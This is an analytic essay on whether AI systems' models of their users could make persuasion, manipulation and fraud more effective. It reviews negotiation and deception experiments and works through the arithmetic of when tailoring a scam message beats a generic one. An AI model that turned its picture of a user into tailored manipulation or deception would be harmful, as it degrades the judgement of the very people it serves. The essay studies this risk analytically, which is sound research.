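# Perspective-taking as an offensive capability in AI persuasion and social engineering

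## Perspective-taking, and what knowing a target is worth

Perspective-taking means figuring out what another person sees, believes, wants and is likely to do. A teacher does it when guessing which step of a proof confused the class, and a chess player does it when working out what the opponent threatens. It does not require affection for the other person, though psychologists have often studied it as a way to help with healing, teaching and settling disputes.

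Perspective-taking also has hostile uses. Anyone who knows what a person fears or hopes for has a fair idea of how to influence them, and both negotiators and fraudsters use this knowledge in their work. Security specialists call an ability "offensive" when it helps an attacker, so perspective-taking is offensive if it makes attempts to exploit someone more likely to succeed. The target is the person whose beliefs or actions someone tries to change. The question now extends to AI because chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text) hold long conversations with individual people, can retain some of what those people tell them, and adjust their answers to it. A system that does this could explain a tax form better, but it could also choose a lie that a particular person will believe.

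### Understanding someone and caring about them

Theory of mind is the general ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions. A girl uses it when she hides the biscuits and expects her brother to look where he last saw them. Perspective-taking is using that ability to consider a situation from a particular person's position. If the girl also tells her brother something so that he will search the wrong cupboard, she is using what AI researchers call planning theory of mind, which means choosing an action for its effect on someone's beliefs. Someone can be good at predicting where a person will search but poor at influencing it.

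Empathic concern means feeling for another person and wishing them well, and it can occur with or without perspective-taking.

Experts make these distinctions differently. In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) brought together 45 researchers, from neuroscientists to philosophers, to agree on a vocabulary. The panel chose "mentalizing" for the general ability to attribute mental states, and proposed reserving "theory of mind" for attributing them using everyday psychological rules of thumb. Two thirds of the panel had treated the two terms as strict synonyms, and most AI researchers still use "theory of mind" in the broad sense given above. The panel also advised dropping "cognitive empathy", because people's definitions of it largely described mentalizing.

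The word "empathy", used on its own, causes the most confusion. Quesque and colleagues define it as experiencing what another person feels while keeping it distinct from one's own feelings, which need not involve wishing that person well. Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues (2008), in *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent*, used the word for an emotional connection close to compassion. Their experiments compared it with perspective-taking in mock negotiations. They told some buyers to try to understand what the seller was thinking and what the seller's interests and purposes were, and told others to understand what the seller was feeling. By Quesque and colleagues' definitions, working out what someone feels is still mentalizing and doesn't guarantee warmth. This kind of comparison therefore tests attention to interests against attention to feelings, which is only roughly a test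 of understanding against caring.

Questionnaires separate perspective-taking from empathy more cleanly. The standard one has a scale for how far people try to see situations from other viewpoints, and another for how much warmth and compassion they feel for others in distress. *Self-oriented affective empathy is associated with increased negative affect* reports a correlation of 0.32 between the two scales in a sample of 259 people, which means that about a tenth of the variation in one (0.32 squared) goes along with variation in the other. Both scales rely on self-report, which is a weakness, but Stietz, Jauk and colleagues (2019) reviewed behavioural and neural evidence in *Dissociating Empathy From Perspective-Taking* and also concluded that the two traits are separable.

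The AI counterpart of this knowledge is the user model, an AI system's picture of the person it deals with. It can be a line in a memory file ("vegetarian, two children, nervous about flying"), a store of old conversations, or a pattern in the numbers that a model computes as it processes a message. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) deliberately defines it broadly, as whatever a system maintains or assembles about a user from retained information, in any format. For each request, the system may select or compute something from that information, and its answer then depends on both the request and the result. An outsider sees only the answers but can, with patience, infer part of the user model from them.

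*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) extracted a model's beliefs about its user from an ordinary conversation, compressed them into a short list of numbers, and checked that the model could reconstruct the same beliefs from the list alone. Editing the list to change what the model believed about the user's intentions changed whether it refused a request, even when the request stayed the same. The study of exploitation can mostly set aside whether such a system "really" understands anyone, because what matters is whether its beliefs about a person are accurate and whether they change what it does.

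### A doctor, a con artist and a scammer

Suppose a doctor has to explain a cancer treatment to a frightened patient. She notices his fear, asks how much he wants to know, leaves the survival curves for later and describes the next two weeks in plain words. The review *Exploring Communication Dynamics Between Patients and Healthcare Providers in Oncology* recommends a similar approach, in which doctors ask at the outset whether the patient wants a detailed prognosis or would rather concentrate on immediate options, and watch for signs of anxiety. The doctor probably also cares about the patient, but concern alone would not tell her which words he can take in.

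Some experimental evidence supports the value of the understanding part. In *Does perspective-taking increase patient satisfaction in medical encounters?*, Blatt, Lelacheur and colleagues (2010) randomly gave 608 clinical students either an instruction to take the patient's perspective or a neutral one before they examined people trained to play patients. The perspective-taking instruction increased satisfaction in all three studies. In the third, the benefit was modest, at a quarter of a standard deviation, and appeared only among students who already tended to take other people's perspectives. Satisfaction among people playing patients is also limited evidence that real, frightened patients would understand their options.

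A con artist may read a victim just as closely while feeling nothing. Psychopathy, a disorder marked partly by shallow emotion and manipulating others for gain, is the clinical extreme, and researchers have used it to test whether people can still read others when they feel little for them. Lockwood and colleagues, in *Dissecting empathy*, distinguish resonating with another person's feelings from identifying what that person thinks or feels, and describe reduced bodily responses to others' distress in people with psychopathy. Their ability to identify others' thoughts and feelings seems less impaired. *Thinking about Others' Minds*, a study of boys with conduct problems, cites work by Drayton and colleagues in which adult psychopaths could take another person's perspective deliberately but did not always do so spontaneously. The review *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*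 describes a brain-scanning experiment with a similar result. When adults with psychopathy simply watched a clip of a hand being hurt, their brain activity did not significantly overlap with their response to real pain. When the experimenters told them to imagine what the person felt, the overlap was similar to that of other participants.

Brain overlap is indirect evidence of what someone is thinking, and most swindlers don't have this diagnosis. Still, these results separate capacity from propensity, which is how often a person or a model does something without being told to. A con artist needs both the capacity and a reason to use it on a particular victim.

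A scammer who sends everyone the same script isn't taking any individual target's perspective. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) explains why emails about stolen millions in West Africa might be profitable even though they seem unpersuasive. The first email costs almost nothing, but corresponding with someone who replies takes hours, so the scammer needs to avoid people who reply and then back out. Suppose a fraction d of the population would eventually pay, each payer brings a net gain G, and each wasted pursuit costs C. Pursuing everybody is profitable only if d is greater than C/(G + C). If one person in a hundred would pay, the gain has to be more than 99 times the cost. Herley guessed that one person in 10,000 or fewer would pay in this scam.

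Under those conditions a ridiculous story is useful because it drives away nearly everyone who would have seen through the scheme later, so mostly gullible people reply. Of the scam emails in a catalogue Herley examined, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the funds and another 34% named a different West African country. A more plausible story would bring in more replies and more victims but less profit.

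This scammer knows a good deal about people in general but nothing about the person reading the email, so deceiving someone does not prove that the deceiver modelled that person's mind. The case also illustrates the difference between using knowledge of a target to choose whom to pursue and using it to choose what to say. Tailoring means changing a message to fit a particular target, and people in advertising and politics also call it personalisation or microtargeting.

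### Persuasion, manipulation and social engineering

The doctor and the con artist both choose their words by reading someone's emotional state, so that skill doesn't separate legitimate influence from illegitimate. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly at Google DeepMind, instead distinguishes them by how the influence works. It separates persuasion, which a target can at least in theory resist, from coercion, which relies on irresistible incentives such as a threat of violence. It then divides persuasion into two forms. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making.

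Deception is manipulation that works by instilling false beliefs, but much manipulation doesn't need them. For example, someone can use guilt to wear down a grieving widow until she signs a document, without ever saying anything false.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, offers a useful version of the test, in which persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. By that test, fitting an explanation to the listener is often a duty. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that an argument in technical language the audience cannot follow does not count as rational persuasion and drifts toward disguised manipulation. A doctor who talks plainly to her patient passes the test because she leaves him more able to decide.

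A doctor could cross from persuasion into manipulation without changing many words. Patients react differently to a treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though the two figures carry the same information. The doctor might choose the survival rate because the patient is too panicked to take anything in, or because it will get his signature before he asks about alternatives. A listener could hear the same sentence in both cases, which makes manipulation hard to detect from transcripts. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

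That coach is also a problem for definitions of manipulation that depend on secrecy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing people toward some goal without their full awareness or understanding, yet the client knows that the coach is shaming him. A definition based on bypassing or degrading someone's judgement covers such cases better, so it is more useful here.

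El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is the damage to a person's autonomy, and it occurs even if nothing bad follows. Outcome harm is the bad result itself, which honest persuasion can also cause. For example, a parent persuaded by good arguments to serve a nutritious meal may not know about their child's allergy. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) based two measurements on this distinction: how often a model uses manipulative techniques, and how far people's beliefs and behaviour change after talking to it. Across experiments with 10,101 people, the frequency of the techniques did not consistently predict success, so a model can manipulate often with little effect.

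El-Sayed and colleagues rank personalisation lowest in risk of harm among six persuasive mechanisms, below flattery-based rapport and far below deception. They see little process harm in it, but add that it can make the harmful mechanisms work better, as when someone aims scare stories at a person already prone to anxiety. On this view, the danger of tailoring depends on how much it strengthens those other mechanisms, which only measurement can establish.

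Social engineering is a security term for getting people to reveal secrets, grant access or send money by deceiving or pressuring them. Most of it is deception, though some comes close to coercion. Because the term is defined by its goal, it covers mass-mailed Nigerian letters as well as elaborate impersonations. Spear phishing is sending a fraudulent message written for one particular person or organisation. It is the purest case of hostile tailoring, because the attacker has worked to find out what that target would expect to see.

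### The argument in five premises

The worry that AI models will turn their pictures of users against those users rests on five claims:

1. People who model a target's mind exploit that target better.
2. AI models can form such a picture of the person they deal with.
3. They act on it when they choose what to write.
4. Acting on it beats a generic message, meaning the best single message to send when nothing is known about the target.
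5. The gain survives outside the laboratory.

"Exploit" here has its everyday meaning of gaining at someone else's expense, which includes more than manipulation. A negotiator who works out the lowest price the other side will accept and offers a dollar more has exploited them without deceiving them or impairing their judgement.

The claim about people supports the argument less than its position suggests. It shows that the mechanism exists somewhere, which makes the rest plausible, but people and models differ in ways that could make perspective-taking less useful to models than to people, or more useful. A human negotiator may forget to consider the other side until an experimenter prompts them to, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. A model trained on a vast amount of human argument may already write such good generic messages that knowing about the reader adds little. Even if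 perspective-taking turned out to be useless to human swindlers, a system that remembers more and can persist for longer might still benefit from it.

Evidence that AI is persuasive does not establish that tailoring is the reason. Simon describes a study with more than 42,000 participants in the UK, in which conversations with AI models moved political attitudes by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. Packing answers with facts made them more persuasive, but fitting them to people's attitudes and demographics had little effect. Simon also doubts that laboratory effects will carry over in full, because experimenters pay people to listen, while a persuader outside the lab must first get their attention.

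### The value of knowing the target

The claim that acting on a picture beats a generic message has an exact form. Suppose a sender can choose among several messages, and that targets come in several types. Write p(m,t) for the chance that message m works on a target of type t. The value of knowing the target, V, is then

V = E[max over m of p(m,t)] − max over m of E[p(m,t)]

Here E means the average over all targets, weighted by how common each type is, and "max over m" means the highest value that any message achieves. The two halves apply these operations in opposite order. On the left, the sender learns each target's type and picks the best message for it, and the results are then averaged. On the right, the sender must choose one message for everybody, and picks the one with the best average. Decision theorists call the difference between the two the expected value of perfect information.

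V cannot be negative, because a sender who knows the type can ignore it. V is zero whenever one message is the best choice for every type, even if some types are far easier to fool than others. In that case, knowing who is gullible would help an attacker decide whom to pursue, as in Herley's model, but not what to write.

Suppose half the targets in a population are type F and half are type G. For example, F might worry about losing money and G might hope to gain some, while message A warns of a blocked account and message B promises a refund.

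| Message | Works on type F | Works on type G | Average over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 5% | 17.5% |
| B | 5% | 25% | 15% |
| Generic | 18% | 18% | 18% |

A sender who knows nothing about the targets does best with the generic message, which succeeds 18% of the time. A sender who knows every target's type sends message A to the half of targets who are type F and message B to the half who are type G. This succeeds with 30% of the F targets and 25% of the G targets, or 27.5% overall. V is the difference between the two senders' success rates, 9.5 percentage points.

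Real senders have to guess the target's type. Suppose they guess right 74% of the time, whichever type the target is. When they guess F and send message A, the target is an F in 74% of cases and a G in the other 26%, so the message works 0.74 × 30% + 0.26 × 5% = 23.5% of the time. When they guess G, the same sum for message B gives 19.8%. The two guesses are equally common, so the overall success rate is 21.65%. The uplift from tailoring, meaning the increase in success rate over the generic message, is 3.65 points. Accuracy of 74% is almost halfway between a coin toss and certainty, but it gives little more than a third of the uplift that certainty would.

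If the sender guesses correctly 57% of the time, message A works on 19.25% of the people guessed to be F, but message B works on only 16.4% of those guessed to be G, which is worse than the generic message. A sender who tailors only when the guess is F, and otherwise sends the generic message, succeeds with 18.6% of people overall, a gain that only a very large trial could detect. Tailoring on every guess succeeds with 17.8%, which is worse than sending everyone the generic message. In this example, message A beats the generic message only if guesses are right more than 52% of the time, and message B only if they are right more than 65% of the time. Measurement is needed to find out how often AI models guess such things correctly.

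Now suppose someone writes a better generic message, one that works on 28% of both types. Perfect knowledge of each target's type then yields 30% on F, where message A is still ahead, and 28% on G. The average is 29%, one point more than the generic message achieves alone. A guess that is right 74% of the time adds nothing, because message A works only 23.5% of the time after a guess of F. The guess would have to be right more than 92% of the time for message A to beat the generic one. Tailoring helps only when people differ in what moves them and the guesses about them are accurate enough. More capable AI could make tailoring more or less useful, since it may sharpen the guesses but may also write the generic message that makes them pointless.

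The choice of baseline can matter more than any other factor. In the original example, an experiment comparing well-matched messages with mismatched ones (A sent to G and B sent to F) would find success rates of 27.5% and 5%. That 22.5-point gap is more than twice V, and most of it comes from how badly the mismatched messages do.

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues ran the fairer comparison with political ads. They first tested many video ads for two policies on more than 23,000 people to learn which ads worked on whom. They then showed over 5,000 others either the best single ad, a random one, or one that a statistical model had matched to the viewer. MIT News reported in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* that matching on one attribute, such as party, could be 70% more effective than the best single ad. Matching on more attributes added nothing, and the benefit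 varied a good deal between the two policies.

The same test has shown less benefit from targeting when AI writes the text. For *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write messages for readers' true profiles, for false profiles and for no profile. All of them persuaded readers, but the ones for true profiles showed no advantage over the best untargeted message. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle and colleagues likewise found no evidence that customised messages beat a single generic one. Poor guessing cannot explain Hackenburg and Margetts's result, because the true profiles were accurate. Either the readers did not differ much in what persuaded them, or GPT-4 could not turn a profile into a better message.

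The formula leaves that last possibility out because it starts from a finished table of probabilities, which a sender would first have to estimate. Tappin and colleagues needed 23,000 people to estimate theirs. David Rand, one of the team, told MIT News that a platform selling widgets sees who bought them and can keep improving, whereas campaigns rarely get reliable information about how people voted. A fraudster is more like the widget seller because he learns who paid. But if only one person in 100,000 falls for a scheme, it will take him a long time to get enough data to learn from.

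## Perspective-taking in negotiation

Negotiation experiments are a good test of whether people who model a target's mind exploit that target better, because researchers can score what each side gets. But a high score doesn't prove exploitation. Suppose a landlord lowers the rent in return for a two-year lease. If the landlord dreads an empty flat and the tenant dreads moving, both prefer this to a higher rent and a one-year lease. Negotiation researchers call finding such a trade "creating value", and taking a larger share of whatever there is to divide "claiming value". Only claiming comes at the other side's expense, but understanding the other side could help with either.

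### A petrol station with no acceptable price

Galinsky and colleagues ran three studies with MBA students on negotiation courses. In the first two, a buyer and a seller bargained over a petrol station. They could not agree on price alone because the most the buyer could pay was less than the least the seller could accept. But each side also had needs that the other didn't know about. The seller wanted money for a sailing trip and a job afterwards, and the buyer needed managers to run the station. A price within the buyer's limit and a promise of work would satisfy both.

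In the first study, 35 pairs had 50 minutes to bargain face to face, and 24 found such a deal. A week later, the students filled in questionnaires about their habits of perspective-taking and empathy. Pairs with higher perspective-taking scores were more likely to have succeeded. If there were no real link, chance would produce one at least this strong about one time in twenty (p = 0.050). Pairs with higher empathy scores made fewer deals, but that link was weak enough to be chance. When the researchers looked at each role separately, only the buyer's perspective-taking mattered. They attribute this to the buyer having to draw out the seller's personal plans and see what they are worth, while the seller has to reveal them.

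This is weak evidence by itself. The researchers estimated the effects of eight personal characteristics from 35 pairs, only 11 of which had failed, so a different outcome in one or two pairs could have changed the estimates a lot. The students also described themselves after the negotiation, so success may have influenced their answers.

The second study was a randomised experiment with 76 new pairs, split into three groups of only about 25. Some buyers were told to consider the seller's thoughts, others the seller's feelings, and a control group was told to focus on their own role. A deal was reached by 76% of pairs in the thoughts group, 54% in the feelings group, and 39% in the control group. The difference between the thoughts and control groups was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but the difference between the thoughts and feelings groups was not (p = 0.089). The study therefore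 supports considering the seller's thoughts over focusing on one's own role, but gives weaker support for considering thoughts over feelings.

Sellers also rated how well the buyer had treated them, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.0 in the control group, 5.7 for buyers who considered the seller's thoughts and 6.3 for buyers who considered the seller's feelings. Sellers facing perspective-takers were also more likely than control sellers to get a deal that met their needs. This is good evidence that perspective-takers created value, and it provides no evidence that they exploited the sellers.

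### Who got the extra points

The third study comes closer to the question because it scored each side separately. Each of 73 pairs, made up of a recruiter and a job candidate, had 30 minutes to settle eight issues. On two issues, including salary, the two sides wanted opposite things and cared equally. On another two, including working in San Francisco, they wanted the same thing. The remaining four allowed trades. For example, the bonus was worth up to 4,000 points to the candidate but only 1,600 to the recruiter, and the values were reversed for holiday time. A pair that gave the candidate the bonus and the recruiter the holiday terms did better than a pair that split both evenly. A pair could earn at most 13,200 points in total.

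Only the recruiters received different instructions. The average scores were as follows, with the recruiter's share calculated from them.

| Recruiter's instruction | Recruiter | Candidate | Together | Recruiter's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on own role | 5,515 | 5,446 | 10,961 | 50.3% |
| Imagine how the candidate feels | 5,092 | 6,619 | 11,711 | 43.5% |
| Imagine what the candidate thinks | 6,220 | 5,930 | 12,150 | 51.2% |

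Perspective-taking recruiters earned 705 points more than control recruiters, and their candidates earned 484 points more than control candidates. The recruiter's share of the combined points was only about one percentage point higher than in the control pairs. Forty per cent of the perspective-taking pairs reached the maximum combined score of 13,200 points, compared with 12% of the control pairs.

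Galinsky and colleagues conclude that perspective-taking helped people both to create value and to claim it, but the evidence for claiming is weaker than their conclusion suggests. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 2,300 points, so for groups this small a gap of 705 is only about one standard error and could easily be due to chance. The gap became significant after the researchers adjusted for what the candidate earned. But when candidates earn the same amount, a recruiter earns more only if the pair has more to divide. The adjusted result therefore largely repeats the joint gain, which explains why the candidates of perspective-takers also showed a significant gain after the same adjustment.

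The division of points shifted most when recruiters imagined the candidate's feelings. Their candidates gained 1,173 points over the control candidates, while the recruiters lost 423, though this loss was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that a perspective-taker would do best individually against an opponent who already feels empathy for them. A swindler with a sad story is trying to create that combination, but none of the three studies tested it.

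Galinsky and colleagues cite more direct evidence on claiming value, from 1983 work by Neale and Bazerman in which people with stronger perspective-taking tendencies won more concessions from their opponents. That work measured an existing tendency, so something else about those people might explain their success.

### Selfish pairs, arms races and coalitions

If perspective-taking works mainly by uncovering trades, it should stop working where there are none. *Perspective Taking as a Means to Overcome Motivational Barriers in Negotiations* (Trötschel, Hüffmeier and colleagues, 2011) tested this by studying partial impasses, in which negotiators settle some issues but get nothing for the rest. In the first study, 80 pairs of students played divorcing couples who had to divide nine possessions. The researchers made some pairs selfish by tying the chance of a cash prize to each person's own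 score, and made others cooperative by tying it to the joint score. They advised both members of each pair either to consider the other's intentions and interests or to avoid being distracted by them.

Selfish pairs who considered each other's perspective averaged 56.0 points per person, as high as the cooperative pairs and close to the maximum of 57. Those who ignored it left more items unsettled and averaged 48.8.

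The second study had 60 pairs negotiate over 16 islands in two phases. In one phase, the sides valued the islands differently and could trade, and perspective-taking raised the selfish pairs' average from 77 to 105 points per person. In the other, they valued every island equally, so one side's gain was the other's loss, and perspective-taking made no detectable difference to impasses or scores. A third study, with 88 pairs, replaced the advice with a card-sorting game in which some participants had to predict another player's moves. Selfish pairs again had fewer impasses after practising prediction, and a statistical analysis traced the improvement to people conceding what mattered little to them in exchange for what mattered more.

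These results strongly favour the explanation that perspective-taking creates value, although advice to ignore the other person may have made the comparison group do worse. They can't rule out exploitation, because both members of each pair had the same instruction, so neither had an advantage. If only one member had taken the other's perspective, that person might still have claimed more of the islands.

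Debra Gilin and colleagues (2013) asked whether the kind of contest matters. Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Perspective Taking and Empathy in Business Negotiations* describes their first experiment, a simulated arms race in which pairs of students earned money by disarming and lost money by bombing the other's country. Students who were naturally good at perspective-taking earned more and reached more peaceful outcomes, while more empathic students seemed to have trouble predicting their opponents' moves. The successful students used their understanding of their opponents to stop fighting rather than to exploit them.

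Empathy was more useful in the next two experiments. Students got to know each other briefly in groups of three, then each secretly chose a partner. They advanced to a round with a cash prize only if the choice was mutual. Empathic students made more matches than perspective-takers, and according to Scientific American's *Empathy in Negotiations Can Both Help and Hinder*, instructions to focus on empathy doubled the chance of a match. The students had to sense who liked them, and thinking about strategy helped little. This limits what perspective-taking alone can do for a con artist, since many frauds depend on winning someone's trust before asking for anything.

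Coalition games with more bargaining give a different result. Cantiani, Erle and Van Beest (2023), in *Taking the Perspective of Your Opponents to Get Favorable Coalition Outcomes*, had 567 people play a three-person game for real money. Players with a stronger habit of perspective-taking joined coalitions more often and earned more. The game is closer to claiming value, because players were competing for places in a coalition.

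*Measured but Not Induced Perspective-taking Predicts Success in Coalition Formation* followed up by testing whether an instruction could produce the same advantage, in two experiments with 1,446 people playing a game about sharing lorry space. One player in each trio received a "performance tip" to consider either the others' perspectives or their own. That player held the most resources, which tends to make people in these games less likely to end up in a coalition, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Habitual perspective-takers again did better, but the tip to consider others' perspectives did not produce the same benefit.

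That test is much larger than the petrol station experiment, though it uses a different game. Perspective-taking may be a skill that a line of advice cannot teach, or the habit may accompany some other quality, such as patience, that explains the results.

### What misreading the other side costs

Another way to value understanding is to measure what people lose without it. Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000), in *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers*, used the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. They gave coffee mugs to some students and asked for the lowest price each would accept, then asked other students the most they would pay. Owners wanted $5.40 on average and buyers offered $1.56. Each side thought the other's valuation was closer to its own than it was. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $2.93, and buyers guessed that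 owners would accept $4.06. In a second experiment, a $2 reward for an accurate guess did not make the guesses significantly more accurate.

The third experiment measured how much money the mistake cost. Each of 26 students acted as a buyer's agent with $10 to spend on a mug. Agents could make one offer to one owner and kept the change if the owner accepted. They offered $4.92 on average, while the owners' lowest prices averaged $6.83. Only 19% of offers succeeded, and the agents earned an average of 75 cents. If every agent had offered $6.50, the most profitable single offer for that group of owners, 62% would have succeeded and the average profit would have been $2.15.

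Agents who knew each owner's lowest price could have offered exactly that amount and kept $3.17 on average ($10 minus $6.83), provided that no owner's lowest price was above $10. Understanding owners in general is therefore worth $1.40 to an agent here, and knowing each owner's lowest price is worth another $1.02.

Owners would feel very differently about these two improvements. An agent who understands owners in general raises the offer, so more of them sell and some receive well above their minimum. An agent who knows a particular owner's minimum pays only that, which plainly exploits the owner. The figure for this second agent is calculated rather than observed, however, because nobody in the experiment had that knowledge.

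In a fourth experiment, Van Boven and colleagues asked some agents to imagine owning a mug and name the lowest price they would accept for it. They named $5.45, while actual owners wanted $7.38. Their offers were no higher than those of agents who had not done the exercise. When deals fell through, participants rated the other person's greed as a more likely explanation than the effect of owning a mug. In the last experiment, agents who received a mug of their own did offer more for someone else's, $6.24 compared with $5.36 from agents without one.

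### Taking a perspective and getting one

*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) provides the best evidence that imagining another person's view reveals little about them, which makes it hard to see how doing so could help anyone exploit them. The paper reports 25 experiments comparing people told to imagine themselves in someone else's position with people given no such instruction or allowed to use any strategy they liked. Participants judged emotions from faces, eyes and postures, judged whether smiles were real and whether people were lying, and predicted which jokes, films or activities a stranger or a spouse would like. In a separate survey, about two thirds of people expected the instruction to improve accuracy on tests like these.

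Instructing participants to take the other person's perspective did not make their judgments more accurate. Across all the experiments, perspective-takers were about a quarter of a standard deviation less accurate than the others. Most of the individual experiments showed no significant difference, so it is safer to conclude that the instruction didn't help than that it did harm. Participants did try, since they reported more effort to see the other person's view and took longer over the standard tests. They also became less likely to assume that others knew what they knew, but the judgments they made instead were no more accurate.

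The final experiment compared imagining another person's perspective with asking the person for it. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted how the other would rate 20 statements on a seven-point scale, such as whether they would like to spend a year in London or Paris. People using any strategy they liked got 4.9 ratings exactly right on average. Those who first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life got 4.0. Those who spent the five minutes asking their partner about all the statements got 8.6, even though they still had to convert verbal answers into ratings. Each group had only about 20 couples, but the advantage of asking was large and appeared on every measure of accuracy.

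The people who had asked were hardly more confident than the rest, so they apparently did not realise how much asking had helped. That may be why people who want to understand someone so often try to imagine the answer instead of asking.

These findings are compatible with the negotiation results. The accuracy experiments required all participants to guess what another person thought, whether or not they received the perspective-taking instruction. Without the instruction, a buyer focused on a petrol station's price might never wonder why the owner is selling. Eyal and colleagues distinguish using what one already knows about someone from making that knowledge more accurate, and an instruction could prompt the first without achieving the second.

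They also point out that negotiation researchers choose situations where the two sides are known to differ. In such cases, moving away from one's own view automatically improves a guess about the other side's, much as someone who habitually calls tails would do better on a two-headed coin by calling tails less often, without having learned anything about the coin.

Negotiators can also get the other side's perspective while they bargain. A buyer who has 50 minutes and is told to understand the seller's purposes may ask about them. Trötschel and colleagues found some evidence of learning in their third study, where participants ranked the other side's interests after several rounds of offers. On an error scale from 0 to 8, those who had practised predicting another player averaged about 4.2 and the others about 4.9. Neither they nor Galinsky and colleagues report how many questions people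 asked, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from asking and how much from remembering to think about the other side. Galinsky's paper opens with Kennedy's offer to Khrushchev in the Cuban Missile Crisis, and even that example depends on getting a perspective, because the adviser who suggested the offer had lived with Khrushchev.

The first premise therefore needs rewording. People do better when they have accurate information about the other side and use it, and imagining the other side's view is a poor substitute. It is less certain that they do better at the other side's expense. The job negotiation was the only one of these two-person bargaining experiments that gave the perspective-taking instruction to one side and scored both, and its recruiters claimed about one percentage point more of the total. Negotiation research mostly shows people using their understanding of the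 other side to find deals that suit both. Other experiments test whether perspective-taking makes people more selfish or dishonest.

For an AI system, the findings about asking people for their perspective matter more than the findings about imagining it. In Behavioral Scientist's *Be Mindwise*, Epley describes perspective-taking as mentally simulating being someone else, starting from what one already knows about others. A chatbot can also ask a person what they want during an ordinary conversation, and it may have records of what they said or did before.

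Asking has limits because, as Eyal and colleagues note, people may lie or may not know their own minds. A haggling seller has strong reason to hide the lowest price they would accept, while someone asking an assistant for help with a budget has much less reason to hide what they can afford. In the experiment with couples, asking about half the statements improved predictions only for that half, but the researchers had used unrelated statements. Real preferences often go together, so a few honest answers could reveal a good deal about a person's other preferences.

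Sales records avoid the problem of reluctant answers. A buyer's agent with a list of what an owner had sold similar things for could get much closer to the $3.17 profit without asking the owner anything or imagining what it is like to own a mug.

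## Perspective-taking in lying, cheating and fraud

Deceiving someone takes both skill and a motive, and perspective-taking could supply either. A man selling a car that has been in a crash could take the buyer's perspective and learn which story the buyer will accept, or he could come to suspect that the buyer is out to cheat him. The skill depends on reading the buyer correctly, but his suspicion can motivate a lie even if it is mistaken.

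### Expecting the worst of other people

Nicholas Epley, Eugene Caruso and Max Bazerman (2006) found evidence for the motive in experiments on sharing something scarce. The Program on Negotiation's *The Darker Side of Perspective Taking* describes one of these experiments, about a cookie-baking contest with a limited supply of good chocolate chips. Half the participants said how much it would be fair for them to take. The others first thought about what would be fair for everyone else, then wrote down a fair amount for each party. This second group named a smaller fair share for themselves but took more chips.

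Another experiment, which Epley recounts in Behavioral Scientist, simulated a dispute over North Atlantic cod. Four people represented different fishing groups. Each saw how much fish the stock needed to survive, how much every group could catch, and what other fishing each group could turn to if the stock collapsed. They discussed a fair solution for 25 minutes, and then each reported how much they would catch the following year. Before reporting, some were told to consider what each of the others would think fair. These people planned more selfish catches, and their simulated fishery collapsed fastest. Because the instruction came after the discussion, it probably changed what people decided to take rather than how they negotiated.

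*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups* (Caruso, Epley and Bazerman, 2006) explains this worse behaviour as a side effect of becoming less self-centred. Someone who considers other people's interests sees that they deserve a share, but also starts to wonder what they will do to get more. If they seem likely to grab it, grabbing first looks sensible. In the fishing dispute, this suspicion made people behave worse even though it was exaggerated. According to Epley, fishermen believe that other fishermen are more selfish than they really are. That fits the finding that imagining another person's view rarely makes judgments about them more accurate.

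Pierce, Kilduff and colleagues (2013), in *From Glue to Gasoline*, tested whether perspective-taking makes people dishonest, and whether that depends on whom they are dealing with. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Dark Side of Empathy* describes an experiment in which 70 MBA students recalled either someone they had competed with or someone they had cooperated with, then imagined negotiating with that person. Some thought about how they would approach the negotiation themselves, and others imagined the tactics the other person would use. Imagining a competitor's tactics made students more willing to use ethically questionable tactics themselves, but imagining a cooperative partner's tactics did not.

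People may not act as they say they would on a questionnaire, so a further experiment gave them a chance to lie. The Program on Negotiation's *Will you behave ethically?* describes an online game in which adults decided how many of their points to put into a shared pool. The researchers simulated the other player and portrayed them as either cooperative or competitive. They asked some participants what they would tell the other player about their own points, and others to imagine how much the other player would contribute and why. Of 358 participants, 91 lied about how many points they had received. When the other player seemed competitive, those who had imagined that player's view were much more likely to lie than those who had focused on their own intentions.

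The researchers interpret this as self-defence, with people deceiving a competitor to avoid being exploited. Another of their experiments fits that explanation less well. They gave 233 MBA students the same kind of recall and imagination exercises, then four minutes to unscramble four sets of letters. Two of the sets had no solution, so anyone who reported solving more than two was lying. Among students who had taken the other person's perspective, those thinking of a competitor exaggerated more than those thinking of a partner. But the competitor had nothing to do with the puzzles, so lying about them could not protect the students from being exploited. Thinking about a rival's schemes may have put them in a more ruthless mood generally.

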